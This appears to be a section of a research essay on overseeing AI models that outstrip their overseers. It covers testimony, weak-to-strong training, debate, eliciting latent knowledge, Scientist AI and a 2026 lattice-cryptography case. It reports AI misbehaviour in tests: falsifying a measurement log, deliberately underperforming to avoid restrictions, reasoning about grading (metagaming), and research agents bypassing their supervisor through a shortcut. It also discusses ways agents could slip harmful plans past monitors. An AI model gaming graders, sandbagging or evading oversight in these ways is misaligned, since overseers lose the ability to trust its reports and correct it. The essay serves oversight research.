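The report shows that a current model can reason this way without prompting, but it gives no rate beyond "occasionally", and the researchers had no earlier versions of the model to compare. Their best guess is that the pattern grew out of metagaming during reinforcement learning. Pretraining could also have contributed, since public text now includes many discussions of how training changes models. Saved versions from throughout training would help separate these explanations, and Apollo asks developers to look for such reasoning during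 training.

### Models that became more reliable

Reinforcement learning can also make a model easier to predict, because its answers vary less from one attempt to the next. If training raises a model's success rate on a familiar kind of problem from 50 to 95 per cent, someone who predicts that it will succeed will be wrong one time in twenty instead of half the time. For many users, this reliability matters more than whether the model works through the problem as a person would. It helps much less in predicting what the model will do in new situations, where there is no record of past success.

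GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the reasoning models OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, cheated in fewer than one in a hundred of Gray Swan's runs. A developer can evidently use reinforcement learning and still produce a model that rarely cheats, whatever effect the method usually has on conduct.

Further training had mixed effects on o3. One test gives the model a goal and a reason to falsify a log of measurements. Between the end of the training that OpenAI studied and the model's release, misaligned actions on this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. On a second test, which checks whether the model deliberately underperforms to avoid restrictions on its use, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent and metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Safety training came between the two versions, so neither change shows the effect of reinforcement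 learning for ability alone.

The improvement on the log test is large, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell what caused it. The model may have learned to record the measurements honestly for good reasons, or it may still have been thinking about how it would be graded and have stopped writing this down. We can predict the model's behaviour on that test without knowing which is true, but its behaviour when it believes that nobody is checking would depend on the answer.

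## Oversight of a model that knows more than its overseers: arguments and tests

When a model produces a result that nobody knew, people have to rely on the model's testimony. An overseer (a person or a weaker trusted system that judges the model's work) then has to decide how far to believe it. Unlike a learner confined to text, an overseer can sometimes check a claim against the world.

### Whether a model can testify

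Most philosophers of testimony hold that only persons can give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three reasons behind this view. First, a speaker must intend to tell the hearer something. Second, the speaker must be answerable for its truth. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives a false answer, we blame the programmer or the user. Third, the hearer must be able to trust the speaker, which means more than relying on it, because someone we trust can betray us in a way that a bridge we rely on cannot.

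Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine is speaking still has the same basis for believing it. Freiman proposes a new category, AI-testimony, for statements that a machine generates and delivers without direct human involvement and that seem to the hearer like a person's.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, reject even the weaker label "quasi-testimony". They argue that testimony makes sense only among people who risk their reputations when they mislead others. They also cite Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine can't be insincere, because if its output departs from its internal state, it has broken down. This argument is much less convincing now, because training can reward a model for a report that differs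 from what its internal state represents, and a model that gives such a report is working as trained.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help anyone decide when to believe a model. He recommends reasoning about models as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. Another thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not a credible ordinary testifier.

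Bell's approach seems the most useful for oversight, because it lets overseers borrow questions that philosophers have already asked about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, local reductionists ask for reasons to trust this particular speaker on this occasion, not just testimony in general. Overseers can look for such reasons whether or not a model's statements count as testimony.

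### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Rico Hauswald, whom Bell discusses, has posed the same problem for a layperson choosing between two AI systems.

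A novice usually can't assess an expert's argument directly, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thought this could give some indirect support for believing the first expert. Answering every objection is poor evidence that a language model is right, because developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters may reward an answer for sounding convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions psychological evidence that people are bad at recognising false statements, even when other people make them.

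Agreement from other experts is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose a second model endorses 95 per cent of the first model's true claims and 90 per cent of its false ones. Its agreement is almost worthless as evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

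Universities certify human experts by having other experts examine them. Benchmarks can test models in the same way when somebody knows the answers, but nobody can write an answer key for questions that no human can answer. As for interests, a model has no salary, but its developer has products to sell, and its training may have rewarded flattery. Outsiders rarely know exactly what the training rewarded.

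Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can look up on the day of a predicted eclipse. Overseers can build a much longer record for a model than for any person. If they check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such claims are wrong, since

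0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This holds only for claims of the same kind. The claims overseers most need help with are missing from the record because nobody could check them. A model that can tell which claims people will check might also be reliable only on those.

### Checking a result in cryptography

How much people must rely on such evidence depends on how else they can check a claim. A computer can verify a formal proof, specialists can study an argument until they understand it, and experimenters can test a prediction. There are also claims that nobody can check yet. Anthropic's cryptography results of November 2026 raised questions of all four kinds.

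ML-KEM and ML-DSA are US standards for encryption and digital signatures that designers intended to withstand quantum computers. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra algebraic structure of the lattices in these standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives its running time for a fixed number of structured blocks as

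n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each block. To see how slowly this grows, ignore the hidden constants and take logarithms to base 2. At n = 256 the cost is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, and at n = 512 it is 512⁹, or 2⁸¹. A cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the blocks larger would therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The standards, however, keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks. At that size the hidden factors are enormous. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform.

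Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, but readers still need to know whether the formal statements mean what the papers say. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that, according to Anthropic, only AI models have compared the two. An error in a definition can make a theorem apply to nothing. For example, a proof checker would accept that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

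Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends tests for AI-written Lean code. It points out that nobody has applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's release of 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with such code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers that had no Lean code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of formalised research, warns that people still need to check that its formal statements match the originals. This is usually much less work than checking a proof, because a theorem's statement tends to be far shorter.

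Specialists had to work out what the theorem meant for encryption in use, because the Lean proofs could not establish that. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, so the overseers relied partly on the kind of source they were assessing. In this case the margin protects them, because even if the attack needed 2⁸⁰⁰ times fewer operations than the estimated 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it would still need 2²⁰⁰.

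Other experts also had to rely on testimony at first. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explained the result to readers on the explicit assumption that it was correct. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised users of the standards to do nothing for now and expected the implications to take weeks or months to sort out. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), responded sooner, stating on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urging organisations to move to them faster. Most people who depend on encryption will never examine the mathematics and have only statements like these to rely on.

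Laboratory tests could show which of OpenAI's protein designs bound to their targets, but nobody can run the new attack, because it needs a large quantum computer that doesn't exist. Nobody can yet say whether a later version will threaten the standards, either. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the systems people use easier to break.

Confidence in encryption comes largely from failed attempts to break it. Anthropic said that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems. The value of that report depends on how well the model searched. Suppose that a system has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden weakness, and that a search would find the weakness half the time. After a failed search, the chance is

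(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent

If the search would have found it nine times in ten, the chance is only about 1 per cent. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the model tried. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

People outside the companies and governments have even less information about a separate group of discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the US government, but they did not publish the details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes US agencies as saying that the discoveries affect some systems in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

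Goldman's kinds of evidence help here. Two rival companies and several agencies agree, but the companies' statements are not independent because they consulted the government closely about what to disclose. The companies are also moving the switch of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, a costly step that is consistent with what they say.

Users can also take less on trust. CIRG encourages them to combine encryption schemes that use different mathematics, so that one unexpected discovery doesn't expose everything.

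### Weak supervisors and strong students

If a model did most of a laboratory's work, checking each of its claims separately would be too slow. Overseers would prefer to train the model to use its full knowledge on their behalf, even where they can't grade its answers. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested a version of this idea by using a small model in place of the human overseer and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues 2024, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*).

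They first trained the small model on correct answers, then used its imperfect answers to new questions to train the large one. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 70, then the PGR is 50 per cent. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

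The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. GPT-4 had already learned about language in pretraining, so the supervisor's answers mainly showed it which task to perform. An extra term in the training objective rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

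Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced a PGR close to zero, and larger students recovered less of the gap. In predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the PGR was usually about 10 per cent, which is worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues could also measure success against correct answers, which overseers of a superhuman model would lack. A strong student can also learn its supervisor's mistakes, and a model trained on human text should be especially good at learning human mistakes.

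*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a way to train a model without a supervisor. A pretrained model searched for a set of answers that were logically consistent and easy for it to predict from one another, and the researchers then trained it on those answers. On several tests this worked as well as training on correct answers and better than training on crowd workers' answers. People are poor at guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, and on this task the method was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for people. The method failed when the researchers wanted the model to prefer poems that mention the sun, because nothing singled out that arbitrary preference. Consistency can therefore bring out ideas that are already prominent in a model, but these may not include what an overseer wants.

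In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. With small open models, two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97 per cent. But the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also looked for shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. The researchers could catch this because they knew what the experiment was supposed to measure.

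### Setting models against each other

Debate makes the experts' arguments, the first of Goldman's kinds of evidence, more useful to a novice. Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, since a debater has to point out only one flaw in an opponent's argument.

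*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time without one. When the judges were language models, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent. The debaters could quote passages, and a program checked the quotations against the story. A new scientific theory comes with no such text to check claims against, so the result is better evidence that debate helps judges who lack information than that it helps judges who lack skill.

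*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how overseers' success changes as the gap in ability grows. It gave models Elo ratings, as used in chess, for four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through a stronger opponent. When the opponent was rated 400 points higher, overseers succeeded in 51.7 per cent of debates, 13.5 per cent of games of Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10.0 per cent of attempts to find a backdoor in computer code and 9.4 per cent of wargames. Even in debate, a judge that succeeds about half the time isn't much protection. The percentages depend on the rules of these games, so they are at most a rough guide to real oversight.

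Long arguments cause a further problem. Suppose a false argument has 100 steps, only one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the error. The honest debater can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who checked one step at random would find the error 1 per cent of the time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have one debater break a claim into parts and the other assign a probability to each. They proved that honesty can then win without either side finding the error, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, a condition many real arguments may not meet.

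### Teaching grandmasters

Overseers could also learn what the model knows. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers collected cases in which the program preferred one line of play to another, then looked for a direction v in this space that separated the preferred positions from the rejected ones:

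v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Among the directions that satisfied this, they chose simple ones, with few large entries. They treated each as a possible concept and applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. It also had to be new, meaning that it explained AlphaZero's games better than it explained games between strong humans.

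Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the new puzzles. They learned only from examples, without a verbal explanation of the concepts.

The study is encouraging because it shows that people can learn some of what a program learned without them. But it had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The teachability filter also removed whatever another network couldn't easily learn, and that material may matter most to an overseer. In chess, moreover, a student who doubts the teacher can play the move and see who wins.

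### Reporters that say what people would believe

Asking the model directly is simpler, but training it to answer honestly is harder than it sounds. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, but the system's internal state represents the theft.

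The owners want to train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can grade it only on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the system's internal state represents into plain language. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Whenever the person is right, the two give the same answer, so

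P(training answers | translator) / P(training answers | predictor of people) = 1

This is the same problem as that of the two worlds that would produce the same text, except that it now arises inside the model. The owners can't find out which reporter they have by using more examples of the same sort, because the reporters would give different answers only when somebody fools the camera. The owners could stage thefts and train on those, but a reporter could then learn to predict what the better-informed people who staged them would believe.

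Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either. A model trained on human text is already good at predicting what people will say, but translating its knowledge of something no person has understood might be very complicated. The problem becomes more serious once a model exceeds human knowledge, because telling people what they would have believed does no harm only as long as they know the answer.

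Experiments with simpler cases have had some success. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. When a model was giving Bob's wrong answers, the best kind of probe still recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones. It recovered 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

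A model can carry the right answer internally while writing a wrong one, and a probe trained on easy questions can often find the right answer on harder ones. But the researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions and had introduced the errors themselves. A probe might work less well on knowledge that people have no words for.

### Treating text as evidence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of model, called Scientist AI, that would keep what people say separate from what is true. It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability that a statement is true. If the data included a sentence saying that a medicine is safe, the system would record that somebody wrote it and treat the medicine's safety as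 one possible reason they did.

Suppose that a manufacturer would call its medicine safe 99 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were harmful, and that both are equally likely beforehand. A predictor of text should give the sentence "our medicine is safe" a probability of

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 89.5 per cent

Once the sentence appears, however, the probability that the medicine is safe is only

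(0.5 × 0.99) / 0.895 ≈ 55 per cent

An ordinary language model may represent both numbers but is trained to output only the first, whereas a Scientist AI would output the second. Developers could use a Scientist AI to help with research or to block another AI system's actions when their estimated probability of causing harm is too high.

In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not describe a working system on the scale of a leading language model. It suggests building on methods such as GFlowNets, which are neural networks that learn to sample explanations in proportion to their probability instead of producing only the best one.

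One objection is that treating text as evidence doesn't add evidence, so a Scientist AI also could not distinguish two worlds that would produce the same text. It could at least report that it is unsure and suggest an experiment, which would be better than a confident guess.

The problem of the two reporters also arises here. Developers want an internal variable labelled "the medicine is safe" to track safety, but a variable that tracked what well-informed people believe about safety would behave the same way in every case they can check. Machine-checked proofs and well-recorded measurements could tie some variables to the facts, but nobody has shown that this would determine what the other variables mean.

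Critics also doubt that a system without goals would stay that way once people use it. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably make a company rich and carry out each answer, and the user and system together would then act like an agent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. Preventing it would depend on rules about how people use the system as well as on its design.

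Finally, no computer can consider every possible theory, so a practical Scientist AI would have to approximate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper from Bengio's group, suggests blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts serious harm, much as the cautious imitator asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. This protects people only if the system's theories include the right one. A capable agent might also search for harmful plans that the system fails to block. If the system wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tried 100,000 of them would get about ten through.
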